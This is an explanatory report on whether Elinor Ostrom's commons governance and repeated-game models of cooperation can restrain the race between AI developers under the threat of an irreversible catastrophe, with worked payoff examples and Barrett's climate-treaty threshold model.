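# Irreversible catastrophe and the limits of commons governance for the AI race

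## Commons governance and the AI race

People who share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal often manage not to ruin it. Commons governance means the rules that such users make, monitor and enforce among themselves. The standard account is *Governing the Commons* (1990) by Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for her work on the subject. Much of that account depends on users dealing with one another year after year. A farmer who takes water out of turn this season can expect trouble next season, and the group can fix a bad rule before the next dry spell. A catastrophe that permanently ended these dealings would leave nobody to punish the cheat or apply the lesson, so it may make the whole approach unworkable.

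The doubt matters for AI because of racing, in which developers or states advance AI faster, or with less care, than they would choose to if their rivals also held back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them stand to gain. Whether commons governance could slow such labs down depends partly on what the labs share.

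### What the rivals share

In economics, a common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and that leaves less for others when someone takes from it, such as fish in a bay. A public good, such as a weather forecast, is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than the person who takes it, such as the noise of a neighbour's party.

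Overfishing is the textbook collective-action problem, in which each party gains from an action that leaves everyone worse off when all take it. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that the users of a commons cannot escape this problem. Ostrom, Burger and colleagues responded in *Revisiting the Commons* by describing the conditions under which users do escape it, though they counted resources that depend on international cooperation among the hardest cases.

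The shared resource that AI developers use up is the amount of danger humanity can tolerate while the technology advances. Each dangerous project takes some of this room for risk and leaves less for everyone else, much as each catch depletes a fish stock. Safety itself looks like a public good, because one person's safety from a global disaster takes nothing from another's, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that existential risk is non-excludable, so nobody can buy a way out of it. The atmosphere also has both aspects. People enjoy a stable climate without using it up, but emitters use up the air's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, in *The Drama of the Commons*, therefore class the atmosphere as a common-pool resource, along with fisheries and forests.

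LaCroix and Mohseni expressed an early version of this view in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020). They observed that guidelines for ethical AI research multiply while the incentives not to follow them remain. In this report, the commons is the shared risk, but "AI commons" also has an unrelated meaning. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's ideas to the AI stack itself, as a resource that communities might own and run together.

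The AI race shares the central problem of a fishery, where anyone who holds back alone loses out and protects little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the fact that each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. If that is right, labs should sometimes want someone to restrain them all at once. Bueno de Mesquita, who worked on another model of AI competition, said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to keep pace.

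Among Ostrom's cases, the groundwater basins under Los Angeles match the AI race more closely than any fishery does. These basins of sand and gravel hold cheap, clean water. Every pumper who draws from a basin lowers the water level and so raises the pumping costs of all the others. Holding back also looks foolish, because a rival may take tomorrow whatever a pumper leaves in the ground today. Ostrom describes these two pressures reinforcing each other in what she calls a pumping race. The second pressure closely resembles the objection that Gan reports from inside the AI industry, that a lab which slows its research may hand the lead to somebody else.

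The comparison with a commons fails, or at least weakens, in several places, one of which is the number of players. Hundreds of boats may work a fishery, whereas six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Small numbers ought to help, since a few firms can negotiate in one room, and in Gan's model each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. But in the same model a single lab, unlike a single trawler in a fishery, can cause the catastrophe for everyone.

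Secrecy is a worse problem. In many irrigation systems, the farmer whose turn is next waits by the canal, so cheating is easy to see and watching takes almost no effort. Competing AI companies can't watch each other's data centres this way. Even the rules can be hard to see. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported on a voluntary framework for advanced AI models that came out of a White House meeting with the large companies in August 2026. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms racing under the threat of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Gan takes from their work the result that a slower pace is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

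Unlike a fishery, the AI race might have an outright winner. *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that firms in ordinary competition over productivity keep roughly proportional positions, but that the first to reach advanced AI might capture a decisive advantage. A decisive victory and a disaster would both be "terminal outcomes", meaning outcomes after which the game is never played again. The size of the winner's gain also determines whether there is a collective-action problem at all. Mutual restraint is better than racing for every player only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh that gain, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that this is an empirical claim. It adds that the players must also take the danger into account when they decide. A developer who thinks the risk is tiny, or who feels sure of winning, has no reason to want a truce. Uncertainty about who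 will win makes restraint more attractive, since even today's leader may expect to lose from an unrestrained race.

The last difference is who gets hurt. Villagers who overgraze a meadow hurt themselves, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm don't own a lab or take part in negotiations. Gan's common pace is the one that would suit the labs best as a group, so by design it leaves out other people's losses. Even developers who cooperated perfectly could therefore settle on more risk than everyone else would accept.

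### Ostrom's principles and the four mechanisms

Ostrom looked for what long-lived commons had in common: Swiss and Japanese mountain villages, the irrigated plains of eastern Spain, canal societies in the Philippines. Their specific rules differed too much to explain anything. At a more general level she found seven design principles, plus an eighth for larger systems:

1. Clear boundaries mark off the resource and the people entitled to use it.
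2. The rules on taking and on contributing fit local conditions.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and either answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Rule-breakers face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
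7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, users organise all this work in nested layers, small units inside bigger ones.

Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that a commons needs every item on it. How well the principles have held up since then has to be judged from the record of real commons. The list also grew out of local cases, and Ostrom (2008) later wrote in *Challenge of Common Pool Resources* that effective governance had proved harder to establish on a global scale. For an AI race, the list matters less than the mechanisms behind it, which are essentially repetition, learning, reputation and graduated sanctions.

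Repeated interaction also helps sustain cooperation. In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation many times, so they can reward or punish each other's earlier conduct. How much this helps depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Ostrom's farmers work the same plots year after year and expect their grandchildren to inherit them, so their weight on the future is close to 1. When outsiders can take from the resource freely, that weight drops, and the situation approaches a one-shot dilemma in which everyone's best move is to take as much as possible. AI developers also interact repeatedly, with every new model, but their horizon may be short. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points to the quarterly pressure on public companies, which leaves little room for safety work that takes years to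 produce results.

Users of a commons can learn from its failures because these are usually small and frequent. Nine canal societies on the Bacarra-Vintar river in the Philippines share a brush dam about 100 metres long, built of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock. The river destroys it every rainy season, in some years three or four times. Several hundred people then spend about a week rebuilding it, and they become very good at this through repetition. Users also learn about one another. A farmer who monitors the canal finds out how many neighbours obey the rules, and needs to know that before deciding whether to keep obeying them. Ostrom thought earlier theorists had missed this private benefit of monitoring, which partly explains why people do it.

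When monitoring catches someone breaking a rule in a village, everybody hears about it, and a reputation for reliability in one matter helps in others. But Ostrom argued that reputation and shared norms were not enough on their own, because all the long-lasting villages also put effort into guards and fines.

Graduated sanctions are penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches, from trivial fines up to banishment. The low starting point surprised Ostrom. Many theoretical models assume that one breach makes everyone else stop cooperating immediately and permanently, but she had never seen a real community behave that way. She argued that an occasional offender is often a decent neighbour having a bad year. A small fine reminds the offender that others are watching, while a large one breeds resentment and may make them stop cooperating. During the depression of the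 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka was stealing wood from the commons, and nearly everyone knew it. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, confident that the hardship would pass, and the forest survived.

Ostrom also records a case where leniency would have been a mistake. During a severe drought in the village of Shiwa, a single farmer who broke a dike could have gained a lot and done the others great harm, so the village needed complete compliance. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended. Commons governance can therefore work without tolerating a first offence, and is not inherently lenient. But conditions in Shiwa were favourable, because the emergency was short, the dikes were in plain view, and the men on patrol were the same men who might have been tempted to break them.

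### Large, irreversible, unrehearsed

Discussions of AI catastrophe tend to conflate three properties, each of which can occur without the others. A disaster can be very large. It can be irreversible, meaning that nobody can restore what it destroys. It can also happen without a smaller, survivable accident of the same kind having first shown people what to fear.

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, yet the world's population recovered. Ordinary influenza had been recurring for as long as anyone could remember.

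The Los Angeles basins also illustrate irreversible loss on a small scale. If pumpers take out more water than the rain replaces, the sand and gravel eventually compact and can never hold as much water as before. Near the coast, seawater moves in. Users would see water levels fall and coastal wells turn salty well before they lost the whole basin. They would also survive its loss. Ostrom put the cost of replacing one basin's storage at about $3.01 billion, a painful sum, but the region would have paid it and its water companies would have gone on dealing with one another. An irreversible loss therefore need not be a terminal outcome for the users.

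The 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo was a surprise without the other two properties. American scientists expected their new kind of thermonuclear bomb to yield about 6 megatons, because they assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would contribute nothing. That form contributed more than the other, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the episode in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* and compares it with an imaginary one, "Castle Bravissimo". Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists had calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not. In Bostrom's scenario, the atmosphere is flammable and this is as easy to overlook as the lithium's contribution. The imaginary case has all three properties, because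 the first mistake would have ended life on Earth. The real Castle Bravo could at least act as a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger, because it showed how wrong a careful calculation about a new weapon could be.

The three properties weaken Ostrom's mechanisms for cooperation in different ways. Size makes a low first penalty, like the one at Shiwa, absurd, but it leaves the players in place and gives them a strong reason to cooperate. Lack of rehearsal undermines learning, even when everyone survives the surprise. Irreversibility ends repeated dealings only when the catastrophe is terminal, and reputation and sanctions then fail too because they depend on later dealings. Even then, developers may meet many times before any catastrophe, and in those meetings they can still watch one another and punish a careless rival. So the fact that a catastrophe would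 end the game does not show that cooperation must fail before it.

Two broader views of such dangers overlap with the theory of the commons. The structural-risk view traces risk to actors' incentives and setting rather than to one actor's malice or error. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats competitive pressure between AI companies the same way. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, civilization is extremely likely to be devastated unless governance becomes far stronger than it is now. In what he calls a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors each have the ability and the incentive to take actions that would or might devastate civilization. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and their combined damage devastates civilization.

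Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The loss does not have to be permanent. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, about extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but deliberately sets the bar lower because, he argues, people would accept drastic new controls to prevent much smaller catastrophes.

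## Repeated games that can end for good

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest collective-action problem, to study how players decide to behave before a possible terminal catastrophe. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. For AI developers, cooperating would mean keeping to a cautious pace, and defecting would mean racing. The table gives one player's payoffs, with the letters economists use for them.

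| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

These payoffs are illustrative, and so are the hazards and prizes in the worked examples that build on them. Nobody has measured such numbers for real AI companies.

### How repetition sustains cooperation

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each if they had both cooperated.

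Now suppose the same two players meet round after round and each follows a strategy known as the grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Write δ for the discount factor. A player who always cooperates gets 3 now, 3δ for the next round, 3δ² for the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now but only 1 in every later round. Cooperation holds if

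R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The defector gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as today, so the gain and the loss are equal. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14.

*Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls this minimum the "critical discount factor" and also treats δ as the probability that the interaction continues for another round. Experimenters rely on that second reading because they can't make people more patient, but they can have a computer end the game at random with a probability that everyone knows.

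The minimum of 0.5 assumes that each player is sure the other will cooperate. A player who thinks the rival is as likely to defect from the start as to follow the grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 to cooperate. Such doubts matter in practice. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. Cooperation was more common where theory allowed it, but rates were high only where cooperating made sense even for a player with serious doubts about the partner.

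From the same data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated how often people would cooperate in the opening round of a repeated game, for one fixed set of payoffs. In the first such game that people played, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent raised cooperation only from 49 to 62 percent. By their fifteenth game, the same change raised it from 20 to 81 percent. People learned how much future rounds mattered by playing whole games and starting again. Developers heading for a terminal outcome play their game only once, so they can't learn this way. They may still do better than first-time laboratory participants, because companies have long experience of other repeated dealings.

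### A danger that nobody controls

The simplest way to add ruin is a background hazard, a chance of ruin per round that is the same whatever the players do. An asteroid strike is an example. Call the chance h, and suppose that ruin comes at the end of a round and leaves everyone with 0 from then on. The next round now takes place only with probability 1 − h, so its weight falls from δ to δ(1 − h). Cooperation requires

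δ(1 − h) ≥ 0.5.

A hazard of 20 percent per round raises the discount factor required for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. A hazard of 50 percent raises it to 1, so players would have to value the next round as much as this one. Because discount factors lie below 1, cooperation is impossible at hazards that high, and the fear that a terminal catastrophe undoes commons governance is justified.

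The size of the disaster doesn't affect this result. Suppose a player counts ruin as a loss of 1,000 points on top of the lost future. The chance of ruin is the same whether the player cooperates or defects, so the extra loss doesn't affect the choice.

Small hazards also weaken cooperation less than their long-run effect might suggest. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) describes "ruin" problems, in which a risk could cause unrecoverable losses, and argues that repeated exposure makes ruin almost certain, however small the chance each time. A hazard of 1 percent per round gives a 63 percent chance of ruin within 100 rounds. Yet it raises the discount factor required for cooperation only from 0.5 to about 0.505, so two players could keep cooperating until an almost inevitable disaster occurs.

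Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, apply similar arithmetic to humanity as a whole. In their model, people face two risks in every period: their own death and an extinction that kills everyone. A purely selfish person discounts the future equally for both. If the population size is constant, someone who cares fully about their descendants can disregard the risk of their own death, because their children will live on and consume in their place. They still discount for extinction, which leaves no descendants, so their discount factor is 1 minus the extinction hazard.

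Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will grow more impatient, and so less willing to pay for anything whose benefits come later, including the prevention of extinction. They make an exception for cases in which people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk.

The exception matters a great deal, because the hazard in the model is constant and nobody can change it. But the paradox can persist even when people can reduce the hazard. With no other reason to discount the future, a hazard of 2 percent a year leaves an expected future of 50 years. Cutting that hazard to 1 percent adds another 50 years, while cutting a hazard of 10 percent to 9 percent adds only about one, because so much danger remains every year afterwards. If the danger were confined to a single period, such as the first years of a new technology, removing a 10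 percent risk would be worth five times as much as removing a 2 percent risk. Whether warnings of catastrophe make people careless therefore depends partly on whether they expect the danger to pass.

### A danger that racing creates

Asteroids don't respond to anyone's conduct, but a developer who races may create some of the danger. A conduct-dependent hazard is a chance of ruin per round that rises when players race. Take the extreme case, with no background hazard, in which any defection brings certain ruin once the defector has collected T. The defector gets 5 and then nothing, so cooperation holds if

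R/(1 − δ) ≥ T, or δ ≥ (T − R)/T = (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4.

The requirement has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. Ruin is a harsher penalty than a hostile rival, since it leaves the defector with 0 in every later round instead of 1. The grim trigger also works only if the rival notices the defection, which is hard to count on among secretive AI companies. Ruin needs no such monitoring, because a secret race is as likely to end in disaster as an open one.

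Ruin needn't be certain to have this effect. If every round with a defection carries a 50 percent chance of ruin, the requirement is about 0.43. The severity of the disaster also matters here, although it made no difference under a background hazard. If defection makes ruin certain and the defector also loses 10 points in the next round, the requirement drops to about 0.15.

Real dangers may combine both kinds of hazard. The next table shows the discount factor needed for cooperation at several levels of background hazard, first when defection adds no danger and then when it makes ruin certain.

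| Background hazard per round | Defection adds no danger | Defection brings certain ruin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 50% | Impossible | 0.80 |

Irreversibility can weaken or strengthen cooperation. A developer has little reason to hold back if it thinks disaster will come regardless, but a strong reason if it thinks its own racing would cause the disaster, even if nobody else would ever find out about the racing.

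Fear of ruin doesn't guarantee a good result. A player who expects the rival to defect expects ruin either way, and does better to take 1 point before the end than 0. Mutual defection therefore remains stable, as in the ordinary repeated game. But the threat of ruin does strengthen the reason to cooperate with a rival who seems likely to cooperate too. The economist Scott Barrett's model of climate treaties has a similar structure when countries know exactly where the danger lies.

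Larger groups can get stuck in the same way. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) modelled a population in which defection raises both the risk of collective failure and the cost of cooperating. The worst state, with everyone defecting at the highest risk and cost, was always stable. Under some conditions, states with many cooperators were also stable, and the population's starting point determined which stable state it reached.

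One reason for this trap is that restraint may add the least safety when it is rarest. In the model in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), each additional defector multiplies the group's chance of escaping disaster by the same factor. If that factor is 0.8, the first defector adds 20 percentage points of risk and the fifth adds only about 8. The paper also considers a form of protection that works only once enough members contribute to it. A lone contributor achieves nothing, however effective the protection would be with more support.

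In both models, strategies with high payoffs spread through a large population. That is a poor description of a few companies that plan ahead. A failure in these models also causes the players large losses but doesn't end the game. Still, the difficulty of being the first to hold back doesn't depend on those features.

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2020) presents a model of climate cooperation that accounts for both the players' patience and a danger that depends on their conduct. Players can contribute to a public good or leave the effort to others. They represent cities, states or unions of states, and their choices affect the chance that the environment tips from one condition into another, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020).

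When the collapse is severe enough and far enough off, greater concern for the future can change the game players face. If they care little about the future, each gains by leaving others to cooperate. If they care more, it becomes a coordination game, in which cooperating is each player's best choice provided enough others cooperate. If they care more still, cooperating can become the best choice whatever the others do, which Barfuss and colleagues call a "comedy of the commons".

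*Caring for the future is key for cooperation to prevent climate collapse* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2020) also describes conditions under which even strong concern for the future changes nothing, such as when a government cares about the future but expects the damage to be mild. The more players there are, the worse the collapse has to be before cooperation is worthwhile, and in large groups the necessary severity grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. One of the researchers, Jürgen Kurths, suggested splitting climate negotiations into smaller groups. Frontier AI developers are already a small group, so in this respect they are better placed to cooperate than the world's governments are on climate.

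Growiec and Prettner's pessimism and this more hopeful result don't contradict each other. Growiec and Prettner take the danger as fixed and work out how patient people will be, while Barfuss and colleagues take patience as fixed and let people's conduct change the danger. But the second model is less relevant to terminal outcomes than its references to collapse suggest, because its environment can recover, which would be impossible after a truly terminal outcome. Barfuss and colleagues treat the time that recovery takes as one of the things that shape the players' choices.

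### When the race can be won

Victory threatens cooperation more directly than ruin does. Rivals that can no longer compete can't punish the winner, so a developer that expects to win needn't fear retaliation.

Suppose again that the discount factor is 0.9, so steady cooperation at 3 points a round is worth 30. A developer that races alone will either cause ruin, worth 0, or win a prize worth 50. If it puts the chance of ruin at p, racing is worth 50(1 − p), which is more than 30 whenever p is below 0.4. Racing is worth 45 at a 10 percent chance of ruin and 20 at a 60 percent chance. In this illustration, a developer would race even if it believed there was a one-in-three chance of destroying everything, including itself.

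Racing would still be a collective mistake. If two equally matched developers both race, each wins at most half the time, so racing is worth at most 25 to each, even when it is perfectly safe. Cooperation is worth 30 to each. But a developer that holds back while its rival races gets nothing in this example. Below the 40 percent line, then, each developer does better to race whatever the other does. Above it, a developer does best to hold back if its rival also holds back.

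Patience sustains cooperation among Ostrom's farmers, but more of it doesn't deter a rival who hopes to win a lasting prize, such as ownership of the whole valley. A prize worth 50 could consist of 5 points in every round, forever. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 then raises the value of cooperation from 30 to 300 and the value of the prize from 50 to 500, so the threshold stays at 40 percent.

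Patience can even make matters worse. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) models two rivals who must keep paying for arms, or for lawyers, until one defeats the other. A fight destroys part of the prize but eliminates the loser, so the winner keeps what is left and no longer has to pay for defence. Because the losses from fighting are immediate and the gains come later, fighting becomes more attractive the more the rivals value the future. An earlier model in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) gave a similar result, with more waste when the rivals valued the future more.

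McBride and Skaperdas tested their version on students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pairs competed for 100 points a round, and each player paid a fee of 30 to stay in the contest. If both chose to split the points, each earned 20 per round after the fee. If either chose to "flip", chance picked a winner, and the fight destroyed 30 of the first round's points. The winner then collected 100 points in every later round while the loser got nothing. A computer decided at random whether the match continued, and the students knew the probability.

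With no later rounds, splitting earned 20 points and flipping earned an average of 5. With a 75 percent chance of each further round, splitting was worth an average of 80 points and flipping 155. The two choices were worth the same on average when the chance of another round was one in three. The students flipped significantly more often when that chance was 50 or 75 percent than when the match was sure to end after one round.

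The experiment had no outcome in which both sides lost everything, so it probably overstates the appeal of a fight that could ruin everyone. Peace in the experiment was also armed, with both sides still paying the fee, so a less expensive peace would compare better with fighting. But the result might not change much if victory came gradually, since McBride and Skaperdas report that their main results extend to contests in which a player must lose a series of small conflicts before dropping out.

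### Whose estimate of the danger counts

The 40 percent line in the example applies to the racing developer's belief about the chance of ruin. The true chance determines what happens afterwards, but it affects the decision only if somebody knows it. Growiec and Prettner likewise point out that people act on their beliefs about extinction, which are highly uncertain because extinction has never happened and can happen only once.

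Suppose five developers put the chance of ruin from racing at 30, 45, 50, 55 and 70 percent. Their average is 50 percent, well above the threshold at which cooperation becomes the better choice, and four of the five would prefer to keep cooperating. The developer at 30 percent expects 35 points from racing and 30 from cooperation, so it races. Adding more developers makes it more likely that at least one estimate falls below the threshold, even if the typical estimate stays the same. The most optimistic developer can therefore determine how fast all of them move.

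Cautious developers may then join the race too. For example, a developer might put the chance of ruin at 60 percent and see its only rival start to race. If it stays out, it gets nothing whether the rival wins or fails. If it joins on equal terms, and a second racer adds no danger, it can expect 10 points, so it joins even though its view of the risk hasn't changed. It would have more reason to stay out if its own racing made ruin more likely, or if losing to this particular rival still left it with something of value.

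Better evidence about the hazard could therefore do more for cooperation than greater concern for the future. Developers would have reason to keep a truce if they all came to believe the risk was high, but if they disagreed about it, some might break the truce even though they all cared about the long term. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that polarised beliefs about climate change may threaten agreements between countries in the same way. Evidence could also show that the danger is low, which would remove the most cautious developers' reason to hold back.

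### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Even when a game never ends, players may not believe each other's threats. The grim trigger hurts the punisher too. At a discount factor of 0.9, carrying out the punishment after a defection gives each player a future worth 10, while agreeing to cooperate again would give each 30. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that players who can talk after a defection may make that agreement. The threat does not deter a player who expects this, because defecting earns 5 today instead of 3 and cooperation resumes tomorrow.

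One remedy is a punishment that the victim prefers to forgiveness. Suppose the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, after which both return to cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.9, the victim gets 5 today and future payoffs worth 27 today, for a total of 32. Forgiving at once would bring only 30.

The offender gets 0 today and the same future worth 27. Refusing to make amends brings 1 point today but postpones the return to cooperation by a round, for a total of 25.3, so the offender accepts the punishment. The original defection brings 5 points but leads to a round of amends, for a total of 29.3. That is slightly less than the 30 from never defecting, so the scheme narrowly deters defection. It requires a discount factor of at least two-thirds, compared with one-half for the grim trigger.

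Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) gives a general theorem on cooperation when punishments are not allowed to harm both players. Evans and Maskin's *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (1989) shows that in nearly all two-player games, sufficiently patient players have some efficient arrangement in which they would never both want to switch from one part to another. Renegotiation therefore makes cooperation harder but does not rule it out. The brief round of amends also looks much more like the small fines Ostrom saw in villages than the grim trigger does.

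Among AI developers, however, making amends in this way would mean the offender holds back while the victim races. If racing is dangerous, the victim risks ruin by punishing. In the example, the victim prefers to forgive if the chance of ruin in the punishment round is above about 7 percent.

This does no harm if both players agree on the hazard, because above the same 7 percent, a single round of racing also leaves the would-be offender worse off on average, even one who expects to be forgiven. The scheme fails when they disagree. Suppose the offender puts the chance of ruin at 2 percent and the victim puts it at 20 percent. The offender then expects to gain from racing for a round and being forgiven, and the victim won't race in return. The victim would need some other penalty that hurts the offender without speeding up the race.

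## Models in which one catastrophe threatens every player

A threat to punish a rival deters only if the rival expects someone to carry it out, but a catastrophe needs nobody to carry it out. If too little restraint would ruin every player, fear of that ruin might make them keep an agreement even in a single round, without the repetition and fines on which Ostrom's villages relied. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, worked out when this is true for countries bargaining over greenhouse gases. His model is the strongest theoretical reply to the claim that an unrecoverable disaster defeats cooperation, because in it the prospect of disaster makes cooperation work.

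### A treaty that fear enforces

In Barrett's game, N identical countries each choose how far to cut their emissions. If a country cuts q units and all of them together cut Q, it receives

bQ − cq²/2.

The first term is the benefit of slowing gradual warming, which every country receives no matter who makes the cuts. The second is the cost of the country's own cuts, which rises faster as the cuts get deeper. If Q is below a threshold, the climate tips and every country also loses X.

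Suppose there are ten countries, b and c both equal 1, and the threshold is 150, so each country must cut 15 units to keep everyone safe. The table shows payoffs before subtracting X.

| What the countries do | Total cut | Payoff per country | Catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cuts 1, the best choice for itself alone | 10 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Each cuts 10, the best joint response to gradual warming | 100 | 50 | Yes |
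| Each cuts 15 | 150 | 37.5 | No |
| Nine cut 15 and one cuts 1 | 136 | 135.5 for the one | Yes |

If all ten countries act as one, each gives up 12.5 points for safety, ending with 37.5 instead of 50. Avoiding the catastrophe is therefore worthwhile for the group once X exceeds 12.5. But a country whose nine partners are cutting 15 gets 37.5 if it keeps its promise and 135.5 − X if it breaks it. It keeps its promise for purely selfish reasons only if X is at least 98.

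The two figures differ because a lone deserter gives up so little. When all ten relax from 15 units to 10, each saves 62.5 in costs but loses 50 in benefits, since everybody's cuts have shrunk. The deserter saves 112 and loses only 14, because the other nine are still cutting. With q as each country's share of the threshold, Barrett's conditions simplify to

X ≥ (cq − bN)²/2c for the group, and X ≥ (cq − b)²/2c for a country deciding alone.

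The two differ only in the N, because the group counts the benefit of a cut to all ten members, while the deserter counts only its own. If cuts had no benefit except preventing the catastrophe, b would be 0 and both figures would be 112.5. Barrett notes that this is surprising, since one might expect a side benefit to make countries more willing to act. In the example, the side benefit lowers both figures, but it lowers the group's much more.

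When X is above 98, the countries are in a coordination game. Everyone cutting 15 units is stable, but so is everyone cutting 1, because reaching the threshold alone would require a country to cut 141 units, which is worthwhile only if X exceeds 9,800. A treaty moves them from the bad outcome to the good one, and Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." Barrett assumes that members can bind themselves to a joint plan, including how they would respond if a country left. If X is 200, the nine remaining members could reduce their cuts to about 14.3 units each, leaving 21 units for the country that left. That country would make the cuts to avoid the catastrophe, and would end up cutting more than the 15 units it would have cut as a member.

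When the loss X is between 12.5 and 98, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot escape it by threatening to abandon safety altogether if anyone leaves, because the threat is not credible. A country that believed it would stay in whenever X was at least 44. But at a loss of 44, the other nine would get −2.5 each if they carried out the threat, and almost 30 each if they prevented the catastrophe with less help from the deserter. The deserter knows they would prevent it. The grim trigger fails for the same reason when players can forgive each other. In the example, the countries cannot sustain a treaty that keeps the world safe anywhere in this range. The best they can sustain is a pact of three members cutting 3 units each, for a world total of 16.

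### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Barrett's deterrent works only if the loss is large, but the countries don't have to know its exact size. If the loss X is equally likely to be 0 or 400, a country that weighs losses by their probability treats it as 200, and the treaty holds as before.

Threshold uncertainty, not knowing how much harmful activity triggers the catastrophe, does far more damage. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 140 to 160. To be certain of safety, each country must now cut 16 units. If the threshold were known, a country that fell even slightly short would lose all of X. With the uncertain threshold, falling one unit short raises the chance of disaster by only 5 percentage points. Cutting that last unit lowers the country's payoff by about 16 points and returns about 1 through slower warming, so the cut is worthwhile only if avoiding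 the added risk is worth at least the other 15. Because that risk is a 5% chance of losing X, X must be at least about 300.

The next table repeats this calculation for wider ranges, always centred on 150.

| Threshold | Cut per country that guarantees safety | Guaranteed safety is worthwhile for the group from | No country gains by deserting from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 15 | X = 12.5 | X = 98 |
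| 140 to 160 | 16 | X = 18 | X = 300 |
| 125 to 175 | 17.5 | X = 37.5 | X = 825 |
| 100 to 200 | 20 | X = 100 | X = 1,900 |

A loss of 500 points would keep the treaty together if everyone knew that the threshold was 150. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, countries left to themselves would cut 1 unit each and make the catastrophe certain, although all of them would be far better off cutting enough to be completely safe. As Barrett says, uncertainty about the threshold can make countries want to cut more yet cause them to cut less. This uncertainty restores the prisoner's dilemma that a known threshold had removed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) supported that prediction with laboratory games in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*.

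Uncertainty about the threshold does less harm to cooperation when the range is narrow. A loss of 500 is still enough to sustain an agreement when the range is 140 to 160, so research that narrows the range can make one possible. Barrett expects that a very large reduction in the uncertainty would help, but warns that natural warning signs may become visible only near the threshold, when stopping short of it has become very expensive. He advises negotiators to concentrate on ways of cutting emissions that can win collective support without depending on a climate threshold.

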